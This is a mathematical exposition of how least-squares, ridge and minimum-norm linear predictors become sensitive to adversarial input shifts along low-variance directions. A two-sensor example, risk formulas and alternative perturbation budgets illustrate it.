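# Adversarial sensitivity of least-squares and minimum-norm linear predictors along low-variance directions

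## Linear predictors, data variance and the ways of fitting them

A linear predictor turns a list of numbers into one output by multiplying each number by a coefficient and adding up the products. People usually choose the coefficients by least squares, which makes the squared errors on past examples as small as possible. The fitted predictor can be accurate on new data and still change its output sharply when an input shifts slightly in a direction along which the data hardly vary. Adversarial sensitivity is the size of that change when an attacker chooses the most damaging shift. It depends on how the data vary and on what the fitting method does in directions where the data hardly vary.

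Suppose each example has a vector $x$ of $d$ inputs and a label $y = w\cdot x + \text{noise}$, where $w$ holds the true coefficients and the noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The inputs have mean zero (if they don't, the analyst subtracts the averages first). The analyst computes fitted coefficients $\hat w$ from $n$ labelled examples. The usual measure of quality is the standard risk, which is the mean squared difference between $\hat w\cdot x$ and $w\cdot x$ on fresh, unperturbed inputs. It excludes the noise in the test labels, which no predictor could remove.

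### Directions of large and small variance

The covariance matrix of the inputs is the $d\times d$ matrix of mean products of pairs of input coordinates. Its eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_d$ are orthogonal unit vectors. The variance of the data along $v_i$ equals the eigenvalue $\mu_i$, and the coordinates of the data along different eigenvectors are uncorrelated. With the eigenvalues in descending order, the data vary most along $v_1$ and least along $v_d$.

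Analysts mostly care about the first eigenvectors in this list, which have the highest variance. Principal component analysis keeps the first few and drops the rest. In *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) prove that, for a given number of dimensions, this choice preserves the most variance and best approximates the data points. Adversarial sensitivity depends mainly on the last eigenvectors, the low-variance or weak directions. From here on, $x_i$, $w_i$ and $\hat w_i$ are coordinates along the $i$-th eigenvector, not the $i$-th raw measurement, so the prediction is $\sum_i \hat w_i x_i$.

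Near-duplicate measurements are one source of small eigenvalues. If two columns of data almost agree, their difference is almost constant, so the data have very little variance in the direction that raises one column and lowers the other. Epidemiologists call this collinearity. According to *Revealing Facts and Avoiding Biases*, a review of common statistical problems in epidemiology, deleting a few records when columns are collinear can change the estimated coefficients unpredictably, even in sign.

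Fine image detail is another source of low-variance directions. Bandeira and colleagues take a 1224 by 1632 pixel photograph of a garden and split each colour channel into components ordered by size. The first ten components give the main features but miss many fine details, while the first hundred give a picture that closely resembles the original. Their example concerns the rows and columns of a single picture, but collections of photographs behave similarly. Broad patches of light and dark account for most of the variance, and pixel-scale texture accounts for very little.

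The label can still depend on a low-variance direction. The covariance matrix involves only the inputs, so $\mu_i$ carries no information about $w_i$, and a label could depend on the texture rather than the patches. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) treats the alignment between the true coefficients and the eigenvectors as a separate factor, and its risk curves change shape with that alignment.

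### Two sensors

Take two sensors that measure the same quantity, with readings $a$ and $b$. The eigenvectors are the normalized sum and the normalized difference, with coordinates

$$x_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The variance is $\mu_1 = 1$ along the sum and $\mu_2 = 0.0001$ along the difference. Each sensor reading has a standard deviation of about 0.71, the gap between the two readings has a standard deviation of about 0.014, and their correlation is 0.9998. The true coefficients are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, so the label depends on the sum of the readings but not on their difference. The analyst has $n = 100$ examples with label noise $\sigma = 1$, and an attacker may later shift any test input by a vector of length at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

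### Three estimators, one eigenvector at a time

The analyst doesn't know the covariance matrix and works with the sample version $X^\top X/n$, where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. This matrix has its own eigenvectors and its own eigenvalues $\hat\mu_i$. In the coordinates of the sample eigenvectors, let $c_i$ be the average, over the training examples, of the label times the $i$-th coordinate. The mean squared training error is then

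$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n (y_k-\hat w\cdot x_k)^2 \;=\; \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n y_k^2 \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^d\left(\hat\mu_i \hat w_i^2 - 2c_i\hat w_i\right).$$

The cross terms vanish because the product of any two different coordinates averages to zero over the sample. The fitting problem therefore separates into $d$ problems with one unknown each. In each problem, the loss is a parabola in one coefficient, steep when $\hat\mu_i$ is large and shallow when it is small.

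Ordinary least squares goes to the bottom of every parabola:

$$\hat w_i = \frac{c_i}{\hat\mu_i}.$$

Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard introduced in 1970, adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared length of $\hat w$. (The name, Bandeira and colleagues explain, refers to the long flat trough in the squared error that appears when inputs nearly duplicate one another.) The penalty steepens every parabola by the same amount:

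$$\hat w_i = \frac{c_i}{\hat\mu_i+\lambda}.$$

The minimum-norm solution is the shortest of all the coefficient vectors that minimize the training error:

$$\hat w_i = \frac{c_i}{\hat\mu_i}\ \text{ if } \hat\mu_i>0, \qquad \hat w_i = 0\ \text{ if } \hat\mu_i=0.$$

When $X$ has rank $n$, which generically happens once there are at least as many inputs as examples, this solution fits every training label exactly, including the noise. This is called interpolation, and the solution is then the minimum-norm interpolator. Hastie and colleagues note that the ridge regression solution approaches it as $\lambda$ goes to zero. With two sensors and a hundred noisy labels, no linear rule can interpolate, and the minimum-norm solution is ordinary least squares.

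Here is what each method does to $c_i$, with $\lambda = 0.01$ for ridge:

| | $\hat\mu_i = 1$ | $\hat\mu_i = 0.0001$ | $\hat\mu_i = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | $c_i$ | $10{,}000\,c_i$ | undetermined |
| Ridge regression | $0.99\,c_i$ | $99\,c_i$ | 0 |
| Minimum norm | $c_i$ | $10{,}000\,c_i$ | 0 |

Suppose that $c_2$ is 0.001 in the two-sensor data by chance, although the sensors' disagreement is unrelated to the label. Least squares then gives the disagreement a coefficient of 10, ten times the true coefficient on the sum. Ridge regression gives it a coefficient of about 0.1 and reduces the coefficient on the sum by only one per cent. In general, ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient by $\hat\mu_i/(\hat\mu_i+\lambda)$, which is close to one for eigenvalues well above $\lambda$, a half at $\hat\mu_i=\lambda$ and close to zero for eigenvalues far below $\lambda$.

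Label noise can produce an accidental $c_2$. Substituting the true rule gives $c_i = \hat\mu_i w_i + z_i$, where $z_i$ is the average product of the label noise and the $i$-th coordinate. The least-squares coefficient is therefore $w_i + z_i/\hat\mu_i$, the true coefficient plus magnified noise. Loureiro (2024), in *Ridge regression*, writes it this way and concludes that noise dominates the directions with small singular values (the singular values of $X$ are $\sqrt{n\hat\mu_i}$). The online notes *3.4 Shrinkage Methods* explain that when a surface is fitted to an elongated cloud of points, the cloud determines the slope along its long axis much better than along its short one. Ridge regression damps the noise along the short axis, but it damps any true coefficient there by the same factor.

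The scale of $\lambda$ depends on whether the squared error is averaged or summed over the examples. Kakade, in *Ridge Regression; Dimensionality Reduction; and Feature Selection*, and Hastie and colleagues average it, which puts $\lambda$ on the scale of the eigenvalues. Bandeira and colleagues sum it, so their $\lambda$ is $n$ times as large, and the 0.01 in the table would be 1 in their formulas.

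### A little variance, or none

The last two columns of the table are easy to confuse. If a technician wires both outputs to the first sensor, $a$ and $b$ agree exactly in all hundred examples. Then $x_2$ is always zero and so is $c_2$, which makes the parabola flat, so every value of $\hat w_2$ fits the training data equally well. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, derives this result for any data set with more inputs than examples. He splits the coefficients into a part along the directions that the training inputs span and a remainder. The least-squares equations fix the first part and leave the remainder free. The minimum-norm solution sets the remainder to zero. This is a convention that keeps the coefficient vector short, and the data provide no evidence for it. Gradient descent from a different starting point would leave a different remainder.

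With a variance of 0.0001, the data still determine the coefficient, but poorly. As the sensors come closer to agreeing, the factor $1/\hat\mu_2$ grows without limit, but at perfect agreement the minimum-norm coefficient drops to exactly zero. Computers work with finite precision, so in practice they need a cutoff between "small" and "zero". Bandeira and colleagues report that programs usually pick a threshold and treat every singular value below it as zero. The multiplier for a direction therefore drops from very large to zero when its singular value falls below the threshold.

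Ridge regression has no such jump, and Hastie points out that it gives identical inputs identical coefficients. Their sum is close to the coefficient that a single copy would have received, though he describes the two as equal. Splitting a coefficient of $b$ into two of $b/2$ reduces the penalty from $\lambda b^2$ to $\lambda b^2/2$, so the pair behaves like a single copy under half the penalty.

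### Sample eigenvalues and population eigenvalues

The fitting formulas use the sample eigenvalues $\hat\mu_i$, but the population eigenvalues $\mu_i$ determine the variance of new test inputs. *James–Stein for the leading eigenvector* gives the classical result that, with a fixed number of input variables and distinct population eigenvalues, the sample eigenvalues and eigenvectors converge to the population ones as the number of examples grows.

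The two-sensor example is well within this regime. If the readings follow a normal distribution, a variance computed from 100 examples is typically off by about 14 per cent, so $\hat\mu_2$ is typically within about 0.000014 of 0.0001. The sample eigenvectors are tilted from the population eigenvectors by roughly a thousandth of a radian. These errors are small enough that the population values can be used in place of the sample values.

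It does plenty of harm when $d$ is comparable to $n$. Bandeira and colleagues simulate 1,000 examples of 500 independent inputs, each with variance exactly 1, so the population has no weak directions at all. Many sample eigenvalues nevertheless come out far from 1. The Marčenko–Pastur law, a result from random matrix theory, puts the edges of their range at

$$\left(1\pm\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2,$$

or about 0.09 and 2.9 in this case. Least squares divides by these numbers. A direction at the lower edge gets a multiplier of nearly 12 where its true variance would warrant 1, and with 900 inputs the lower edge falls to about 0.003.

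The sample eigenvectors are also unreliable. In the same paper, giving one direction an extra variance of 0.5 leaves the histogram of sample eigenvalues looking unchanged. The extra variance has to exceed $\sqrt{d/n}$, here about 0.71, before an eigenvalue stands out from the rest. Below that threshold, the leading sample eigenvector is uncorrelated with the true direction in the limit of large $n$ and $d$.

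With more inputs than examples, some sample eigenvalues must be zero. For instance, 100 examples of 300 inputs each have no sample variance along at least 200 directions, even if every population eigenvalue is positive. New examples will then vary along those directions. The minimum-norm solution has no component there, and Hastie and colleagues show that this omission adds to the standard risk an amount equal to the population variance of the omitted part of the true rule. This amount is small if the population variance along those directions is small.

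### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model's error as large as possible. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker add any vector up to a given length to a test input, while the target value stays fixed. Adding a vector $\delta$ changes a linear predictor's output by $\hat w\cdot\delta$, whatever the input, so a shift of length $t$ along $v_i$ changes it by $t\,\hat w_i$. The size of $\hat w_i$ is thus the sensitivity along that direction. The variance $\mu_i$ does not appear in this expression, because the attacker can move inputs away from where the data usually lie.

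Interest in such attacks comes largely from neural networks, but Ribeiro and Schön argue that linear models are a natural setting for studying them despite their simplicity, because they can be vulnerable too and they reproduce benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well. The worst shift also has a closed form, so there is no need to search for a stronger attack.

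Hastie and colleagues offer a more direct link between networks and linear models. A network with very many weights may change them so little during training that it behaves like a model linear in those weights. This link seems less useful for reasoning about attacks than about ordinary prediction, because the linearized network still depends nonlinearly on its raw input, and an attacker who alters pixels can't move the network's internal features in whatever direction they choose. Hastie and colleagues restrict the correspondence to training in which the weights barely move, and warn that learning the features could change the behaviour significantly.

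In the two-sensor example, the attacker directly changes the readings that the model uses. To use the whole budget of 0.1 along the difference, the attacker raises one reading by 0.07 and lowers the other by 0.07. Each change is a tenth of that sensor's ordinary standard deviation and would pass unnoticed on its own, but the shift along the difference is ten standard deviations. Because $w_2 = 0$, the true function keeps its value, so the shift is a consistent perturbation, but the prediction still moves by $0.1\,\hat w_2$.

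## How worst-case error depends on each coefficient

Before an attack, the prediction at an input $x$ has error $e=(\hat w-w)\cdot x$. If the true value stays at $w\cdot x$, shifting the input by $\delta$ changes the error to $e+\hat w\cdot\delta$, so the attacker wants $\hat w\cdot\delta$ to have the same sign as $e$ and the largest possible magnitude.

### The worst shift of a given length

Suppose $\delta$ may have any Euclidean length up to $\varepsilon$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its effect:

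$$|\hat w\cdot\delta|\;\le\;\|\hat w\|\,\|\delta\|\;\le\;\varepsilon\|\hat w\|.$$

The effect reaches this limit when $\delta$ is parallel to $\hat w$ and uses the whole budget. The attacker therefore adds either $\varepsilon\hat w/\|\hat w\|$ or its negative, depending on the sign of $e$, and the absolute error grows from $|e|$ to $|e|+\varepsilon\|\hat w\|$. Squaring this and averaging over test inputs gives the adversarial risk. With $R$ for the standard risk,

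$$R_{\text{adv}} \;=\; R \;+\; 2\varepsilon\|\hat w\|\,\mathbb E|e| \;+\; \varepsilon^2\|\hat w\|^2 .$$

The middle term depends on the shape of the input distribution. If the inputs are Gaussian, $e$ is Gaussian too, with variance $R$, and the mean absolute value of a Gaussian variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$ times its standard deviation. This gives the exact formula in Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*:

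$$R_{\text{adv}} \;=\; R \;+\; 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\|\hat w\|\sqrt R \;+\; \varepsilon^2\|\hat w\|^2 .$$

For other distributions, $\mathbb E|e|$ lies somewhere between zero and $\sqrt R$. From this, Ribeiro and Schön derive the bounds

$$R+\varepsilon^2\|\hat w\|^2\;\le\; R_{\text{adv}}\;\le\;2\left(R+\varepsilon^2\|\hat w\|^2\right).$$

The lower bound is also the risk when an attacker adds the same vector $\varepsilon\hat w/\|\hat w\|$ to every input. This sometimes reduces the error and sometimes increases it, so the middle term averages to zero because $e$ has mean zero. Knowing the sign of each error therefore lets the attacker multiply this risk by at most two, or at most 1.80 with Gaussian inputs. A tighter approximation for Gaussian inputs is $(\sqrt R+\varepsilon\|\hat w\|)^2$, which Scetbon and Dohmatob prove is never below the adversarial risk and never more than 1.1124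 times as large.

In the two-sensor example, suppose the fitted coefficients are 1 on the sum and 10 on the difference, while the true ones are 1 and 0. The standard risk is $0.0001\times 10^2=0.01$, one per cent of the variance of the true values. The attack adds $0.1\times\sqrt{101}\approx 1.005$ to every absolute error, and with Gaussian readings the adversarial risk is 1.18. Under attack, the predictor does worse than one that always outputs zero, whose risk is 1 with or without an attacker.

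Ratios of adversarial to standard risk may not be comparable across papers, because papers define the risks differently. Ribeiro and Schön measure errors against noisy labels, which adds $\sigma^2$ to $R$ wherever $R$ appears. *Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023), a second paper with the same main title, also uses noisy labels. In the example, adversarial risk is 118 times standard risk without the label noise and 3.6 times with it, for the same predictor and attack.

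### Budgets in other norms

The attacker's limit can be measured in any norm. The largest value of $\hat w\cdot\delta$ over shifts $\delta$ of norm at most one is the dual norm of $\hat w$, written $\|\hat w\|_*$. The derivation, formula and bounds above still hold with $\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_*$ in place of $\varepsilon\|\hat w\|$. The dual of the $\ell_p$ norm is the $\ell_q$ norm, where $1/p+1/q=1$, so the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

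In terms of the raw readings, the two-sensor predictor is $7.78a-6.36b$. Three kinds of budget, each with $\varepsilon=0.1$, give:

| What the budget limits | Worst shift | Dual norm | Error added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | parallel to $\hat w$ | root of the sum of squares | 1.00 |
| Largest change to any one input | every input by $\varepsilon$, with the sign of its coefficient | sum of absolute values | 1.41 |
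| Sum of the absolute changes | everything on the input with the largest coefficient | largest absolute value | 0.78 |

The second row is the usual model for images, where each pixel may change a little. Ribeiro and Schön point out that the fast gradient sign method, a common attack on neural networks, replaces the network by its linear approximation at the input and then applies exactly this shift. The last two rows need the coefficients on the raw inputs, because those norms change when the coordinate axes rotate. Only the Euclidean case can use the coefficients on either the raw inputs or the eigenvectors, because rotation preserves Euclidean length.

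Earlier work on robust optimization found a similar correspondence in training, where the limit on the adversary determines which norm of the coefficients is penalized. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) considers least squares when an adversary disturbs the features. If the disturbances of different features are not coupled, the robust problem is equivalent to least squares with a weighted penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients, which is a form of the lasso. If the limit applies to the squared size of the whole disturbance matrix, an older result gives Tikhonov regularization, which includes ridge regression.

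### Standard risk and attack term, direction by direction

With a Euclidean budget, both parts of the bound are sums over the eigenvectors:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^d \mu_i(\hat w_i-w_i)^2,\qquad \varepsilon^2\|\hat w\|^2=\varepsilon^2\sum_{i=1}^d \hat w_i^2 .$$

Standard risk weights each squared coefficient error by the variance of the data along its direction, while the attack term weights all squared coefficients equally. If the true coefficient $w_i$ is zero, a fitted coefficient of $a$ adds $\mu_i a^2$ to the standard risk and $\varepsilon^2a^2$ to the attack term. These amounts are equal when the standard deviation of the data along $v_i$ is $\varepsilon$. In the two-sensor example, a spurious coefficient on the sum adds a hundred times as much to the standard risk as to the attack term, and a spurious coefficient on the difference adds a hundred times as much to the attack term as to the standard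 risk.

Because of this weighting, a fit can move closer to the true coefficients and still predict worse. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives a three-dimensional example in which the only training point leaves two coefficients undetermined, so the minimum-norm fit sets both to zero. Suppose their true values are 1 on a weaker direction and 0 on a stronger one, with variances $\mu_{\text{weak}}$ and $\mu_{\text{strong}}$. Adding one correctly labelled point with equal components along both directions changes both fitted values to 1/2. The sum of squared coefficient errors falls from 1 to 1/2, but the standard risk changes from $\mu_{\text{weak}}$ to $(\mu_{\text{weak}}+\mu_{\text{strong}})/4$, which is an increase whenever the stronger direction has more than three times the variance of the weaker.

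The worst shift has a component of $\varepsilon\hat w_i/\|\hat w\|$ along $v_i$, up to a common sign. It is parallel to $\hat w$, so it lies in weak directions only if $\hat w$ does. Least squares gives coefficients of 1 along the sum and 10 along the difference. The difference therefore accounts for 99 per cent of the worst shift's squared length, and the attacker raises one reading by 0.077 and lowers the other by 0.063. Ridge regression with $\lambda=0.01$ on the same data gives coefficients of 0.99 and 0.099. The sum then accounts for 99 per cent of the squared length, and the attacker raises both readings or lowers both.

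Some sensitivity remains even if every weak coefficient is zero. Predictions with standard deviation $s$ require a coefficient vector of length at least $s/\sqrt{\mu_1}$, since the strongest direction produces the most variation per unit of coefficient. Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, uses this to show when no linear predictor can keep both of its risks, label noise included, within a constant factor of $\sigma^2$. For Euclidean attacks, this happens when the signal variance is large compared with the noise and $\varepsilon$ is well above $\sigma\sqrt{\mu_1}$ divided by the standard deviation of the true values. That ratio is 1 in the two-sensor example, ten times the attacker's budget, so the limit is not what makes the least-squares fit fragile there. (If the attacker can change every input separately and all inputs have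 variance 1, the corresponding threshold shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$.)

### Three premises

The argument that weak directions make accurate predictors vulnerable needs three premises:

1. A coefficient on a weak direction can be large at little cost in standard risk.
2. The attacker's budget doesn't shrink where the data's variance is small.
3. The right answer stays the same when the attacker shifts the input.

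Together they imply that some accurate predictors make large errors after small shifts, but not that any particular fitting method produces such a predictor.

### Large coefficients at little cost

If an extra standard risk of $\eta$ is acceptable, the fitted coefficient on a direction with $w_i=0$ can be as large as $\sqrt{\eta/\mu_i}$. For $\eta=0.01$, the limit is 0.1 on the sum of the two readings and 10 on their difference. If the variance of the difference were 0.000001, its limit would be 100. The same reasoning applies to any linear predictor and any covariance matrix with small eigenvalues.

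An analyst using an ordinary test set may well miss such a coefficient. With a noise variance of 1, the predictor's mean squared error on noisy test labels is 1.01 on average, compared with 1 for the true rule. Even an analyst who knew the noise variance would need roughly 80,000 test examples to detect that gap at two standard errors. Comparing the predictor with the true rule on the same examples would reduce this to around 1,600, but the analyst would need to have the true rule, or another better predictor, for such a comparison.

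### A budget that ignores the data's spread

A Euclidean budget of 0.1 allows a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation along the sum of the readings and ten standard deviations along their difference. Such an attack can still count as small under Dohmatob and Scetbon's criterion, which requires $\varepsilon$ to be much less than the average length of a data point. That length comes mostly from the high-variance directions. Even when the variances are all equal, the criterion can allow very large shifts along a single direction. With $d$ independent inputs of variance 1, data points have a length of about $\sqrt d$, and a budget of $\sqrt{d/\log d}$ counts as small in the limit of large $d$. For 10,000 inputs, this budget allows a shift of 33 standard deviations along any direction.

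The alternative is to measure the shift in units of the data's own spread. The Mahalanobis norm with the inverse covariance matrix divides each component of the shift by the standard deviation along its direction. A budget of $\tau$ standard deviations then means

$$\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\delta_i^2}{\mu_i}\le\tau^2 .$$

Write $\delta_i=\sqrt{\mu_i}\,u_i$. The constraint becomes $\|u\|\le\tau$ and the change in the prediction becomes $\sum_i(\sqrt{\mu_i}\,\hat w_i)\,u_i$. By Cauchy–Schwarz again, the largest possible change is

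$$\tau\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^d\mu_i\hat w_i^2},$$

which is $\tau$ times the standard deviation of the predictions. A weak coefficient now has a weight of $\mu_i$ in the attack term as well as in the standard risk.

With this budget the argument fails. The standard deviation of the predictions exceeds that of the true values by at most $\sqrt R$, so an accurate predictor can't be much more sensitive than the true rule. Setting $\tau=0.1$ in the two-sensor example, the attack adds 0.1005 to the error of the least-squares predictor and 0.1 to the error of the true rule. Under the Euclidean attack, the figures were 1.005 and 0.1. (The best predictor changes as well: up to constant factors, a formula in Dohmatob and Scetbon shrinks every true coefficient by the same proportion.)

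*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) recommends Mahalanobis budgets because real features differ in scale and are correlated, and Euclidean distance ignores both properties. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a related result for classification. For two Gaussian classes and a maximum-likelihood classifier, it traces vulnerability exactly to the mismatch between the Mahalanobis distance of the data and the attacker's Euclidean distance. Ordinary maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters in that setting, so estimation error does not contribute to the vulnerability.

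Which budget is realistic depends on what the attacker can reach. Someone who can alter the two sensor readings in transit can make them disagree by any amount. Someone who can only change the quantity that both sensors measure moves the readings together and can hardly affect their difference. A filter that rejects readings far outside their usual pattern also imposes something like a Mahalanobis budget, and would easily catch a disagreement of ten standard deviations. So this premise holds only for some attackers, and the predictor doesn't determine which.

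Standardizing features does not by itself remove the mismatch, because changing units without converting the budget changes which perturbations the attacker can make. Ribeiro and Schön consider the simplest case, in which the analyst divides every input by a constant and multiplies the coefficients by the same constant. Predictions and standard risk do not change. Ribeiro and Schön prove that, if the budget keeps its numerical value, the effect on adversarial risk is the same as multiplying the budget by that constant in the original units.

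Scaling each feature to variance 1 does somewhat more. If the features are uncorrelated, a Euclidean ball in the new coordinates is a Mahalanobis ball in the old ones. Correlated features, however, keep their weak directions. The two sensor readings already have nearly equal variances, and scaling both to 1 gives eigenvalues of 1.9998 and 0.0002, whose ratio is still about 10,000. Making the eigenvalues equal requires whitening the data, which means multiplying each input by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Whitening still does not protect against an attacker who alters the raw readings. A shift of 0.1 in the raw difference becomes a shift of 10 in the whitened one, and the prediction changes by the same amount as before. Both scaling and whitening can change which predictor ridge regression or minimum norm selects, because those methods depend on the length of the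 coefficient vector. Ordinary least squares makes the same predictions in any units when its solution is unique.

### Whether the right answer changes

The third premise holds in the original example, where the true coefficient on the difference is zero. Suppose instead that the sensors are thermometers on either side of a thin panel, and the label depends on both the overall temperature and the temperature difference across the panel. Let the true coefficients be 1 on the overall temperature and 10 on the difference, with the same variances as before. A predictor with these coefficients has zero standard risk, but an input shift of 0.1 changes its output by about 1.

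Whether this is an error depends on what the attacker has done. If the attacker only falsified the readings, the right answer is still $w\cdot x$. Even a perfect predictor then gives a wrong output, and the formula for $R_{\text{adv}}$ measures the error correctly. If the attacker actually cooled one side of the panel, the right answer becomes $w\cdot(x+\delta)$, and a good predictor's output should change to match. The error is then $(\hat w-w)\cdot(x+\delta)$, and the worst shift adds $\varepsilon\|\hat w-w\|$ instead of $\varepsilon\|\hat w\|$.

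Another approach is to allow only consistent perturbations, which Raghunathan and colleagues define in general as changes to the input that leave the distribution of the label unchanged. For a linear rule this means $w\cdot\delta=0$, the restriction that Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) impose on Euclidean attacks in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. The attacker then can't exploit the part of $\hat w$ parallel to $w$, so the attack adds $\varepsilon\|\hat w_\perp\|$ to the error, where $\hat w_\perp$ is the part of $\hat w$ perpendicular to $w$. Donhauser and colleagues show that, with equal input variances and no label noise, squared error perpendicular to $w$ has a weight of $1+\varepsilon^2$ in the robust risk and squared error parallel to $w$ has a weight of 1, apart from a cross term.

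The three definitions can rank predictors in opposite orders. With Gaussian readings and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the adversarial risks are:

| True coefficients | Fitted coefficients | Any shift, answer fixed | Any shift, answer follows the input | Consistent shifts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 10 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 | 1.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 10 | 1 and 0 | 0.036 | 1.17 | 0.036 |

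A large coefficient is harmful on all three definitions if it fits an accident in the training data, but if it matches the truth, it is harmful only when the answer stays fixed under every shift. The predictor in the last row leaves out a real effect, so it looks robust if the attacker falsifies readings but fails badly if the temperatures really change. Consistent shifts barely expose the omission because they must be at right angles to the true coefficients. The true coefficients here point mostly along the difference, so 99 per cent of the squared length of a consistent shift lies along the sum, which is the high-variance direction and not the weak one.

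Dohmatob and Scetbon analyse the fixed-answer case for many inputs. They let the eigenvalues fall as $\mu_i\approx i^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1$ and the squared true coefficients as $w_i^2\approx i^{-\gamma}$. The variance of the true values stays bounded as inputs are added, but $\|w\|^2$ stays bounded only if $\gamma>1$. With 10,000 inputs, $\|w\|^2$ is 10,000 for $\gamma=0$, about 9.8 for $\gamma=1$ and about 1.6 for $\gamma=2$. They conclude that accuracy and robustness are compatible, up to constant factors, when $\gamma>1$. When $\gamma\le 1$, they find that even the true rule is not robust, and robustness requires giving up some accuracy. The true rule's lack of robustness is a serious problem if attackers falsify inputs, because the correct answer stays the same. If the inputs really change, the correct answer changes with them, and the same calculation counts the true rule's correct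 predictions as errors.

In practice nobody knows $w$, so nobody can check directly that a perturbation is consistent. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that perturbations too small for people to notice are consistent by definition, since a person classifies the image correctly before and after. That seems right for photographs whose labels come from human judgement, but it doesn't apply to the thermometers, where a person could easily overlook a temperature difference that matters to the label.

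Small unrestricted perturbations can also change many true labels. In a classification experiment by Donhauser and colleagues, the true label is the sign of a single Gaussian input with variance 1, and the attacker may change every input by up to 0.1. About 8 per cent of the training data lie within 0.1 of zero on this input, so their true labels change. Even so, classifiers trained with consistent perturbations and with unrestricted ones had similar robust risks.

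## Label noise and large coefficients in ordinary least squares

The least-squares coefficient along the $i$-th direction is the true coefficient $w_i$ plus a noise term $z_i/\hat\mu_i$. This noise term is the coefficient's only error when there are more examples than inputs and every direction has some sample variance.

### The variance of a fitted coefficient

Hold the training inputs fixed, and suppose that the label noise $\xi_k$ is independent from one example to the next. Write $x_{ki}$ for the $i$-th coordinate of example $k$. Then

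$$z_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n \xi_k x_{ki},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(z_i)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^n x_{ki}^2=\frac{\sigma^2\hat\mu_i}{n}.$$

Dividing $z_i$ by $\hat\mu_i$ divides its variance by $\hat\mu_i^2$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat w_i)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n\hat\mu_i}\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{n\mu_i}.$$

Along a weak direction, $z_i$ is small because the inputs there are small, but dividing by $\hat\mu_i$ more than offsets this. The approximation is good when $n$ is much larger than $d$. For Gaussian inputs, the exact average over training sets has $n-d-1$ in place of $n$. The difference is 3 per cent in the two-sensor example but grows without limit as $d$ approaches $n$.

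To get the effect on standard risk, multiply the variance by $\mu_i$. To get the effect on the attack term, multiply it by $\varepsilon^2$:

$$\mu_i\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n\mu_i}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n},\qquad \varepsilon^2\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n\mu_i}.$$

Every direction adds the same amount to standard risk, however weak it is. The fit leaves a large coefficient error where the training inputs hardly vary, but ordinary test inputs hardly vary there either, and the two effects cancel exactly. The attack term has no such cancellation. The expected squared length of the coefficient vector is

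$$\mathbb E\|\hat w\|^2\approx\|w\|^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^d\frac1{\mu_i},$$

and the smallest eigenvalues dominate the sum.

Ribeiro and Schön give the same split without the approximation. If $\Sigma$ is the population covariance and $\hat\Sigma$ is the sample covariance, noise adds $(\sigma^2/n)\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma)$ to standard risk and $(\sigma^2/n)\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma^{-1})$ to the squared length. The factor $\Sigma$ in the first trace offsets the small eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$, but nothing offsets them in the second. Hastie and colleagues point out that when there are fewer inputs than examples, the standard risk of least squares doesn't depend on the true coefficients or the covariance. We therefore can't tell from standard risk how weak the weakest direction is. If the variance of the sensors' difference fell from 0.0001 to 0.000001, standard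 risk would stay the same, but the typical coefficient on the difference would grow tenfold and its attack term a hundredfold.

### The noise in the two-sensor fit

With $n=100$, $\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formulas give:

| | Sum of the readings | Difference of the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the data | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Typical coefficient error (standard deviation) | 0.1 | 10 |
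| Average addition to standard risk | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average addition to the attack term | 0.0001 | 1 |

The coefficient of 10 on the difference, which came from a chance value of $c_2=0.001$, is therefore an ordinary result for these data. If the noise is Gaussian, the coefficient's magnitude exceeds 10 in about a third of training sets and is below 1 in about 8 per cent. If the readings are also Gaussian, the adversarial risk averages roughly 1.25 over training sets, compared with 0.01 for the true rule.

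The fitted rule looks stranger in terms of the sensors' own weights. Written that way, the prediction is

$$\frac{\hat w_1+\hat w_2}{\sqrt2}\,a+\frac{\hat w_1-\hat w_2}{\sqrt2}\,b .$$

The true weights are 0.71 on each sensor. Coefficients of 1 and 10 give weights of 7.78 and −6.36, and coefficients of 1 and −10 give the same weights in reverse order. Each weight has a standard deviation of about 7.1, but their sum is $\sqrt2\,\hat w_1$, with a standard deviation of only 0.14. The data determine the total weight on the two sensors well but barely constrain how it is divided between them.

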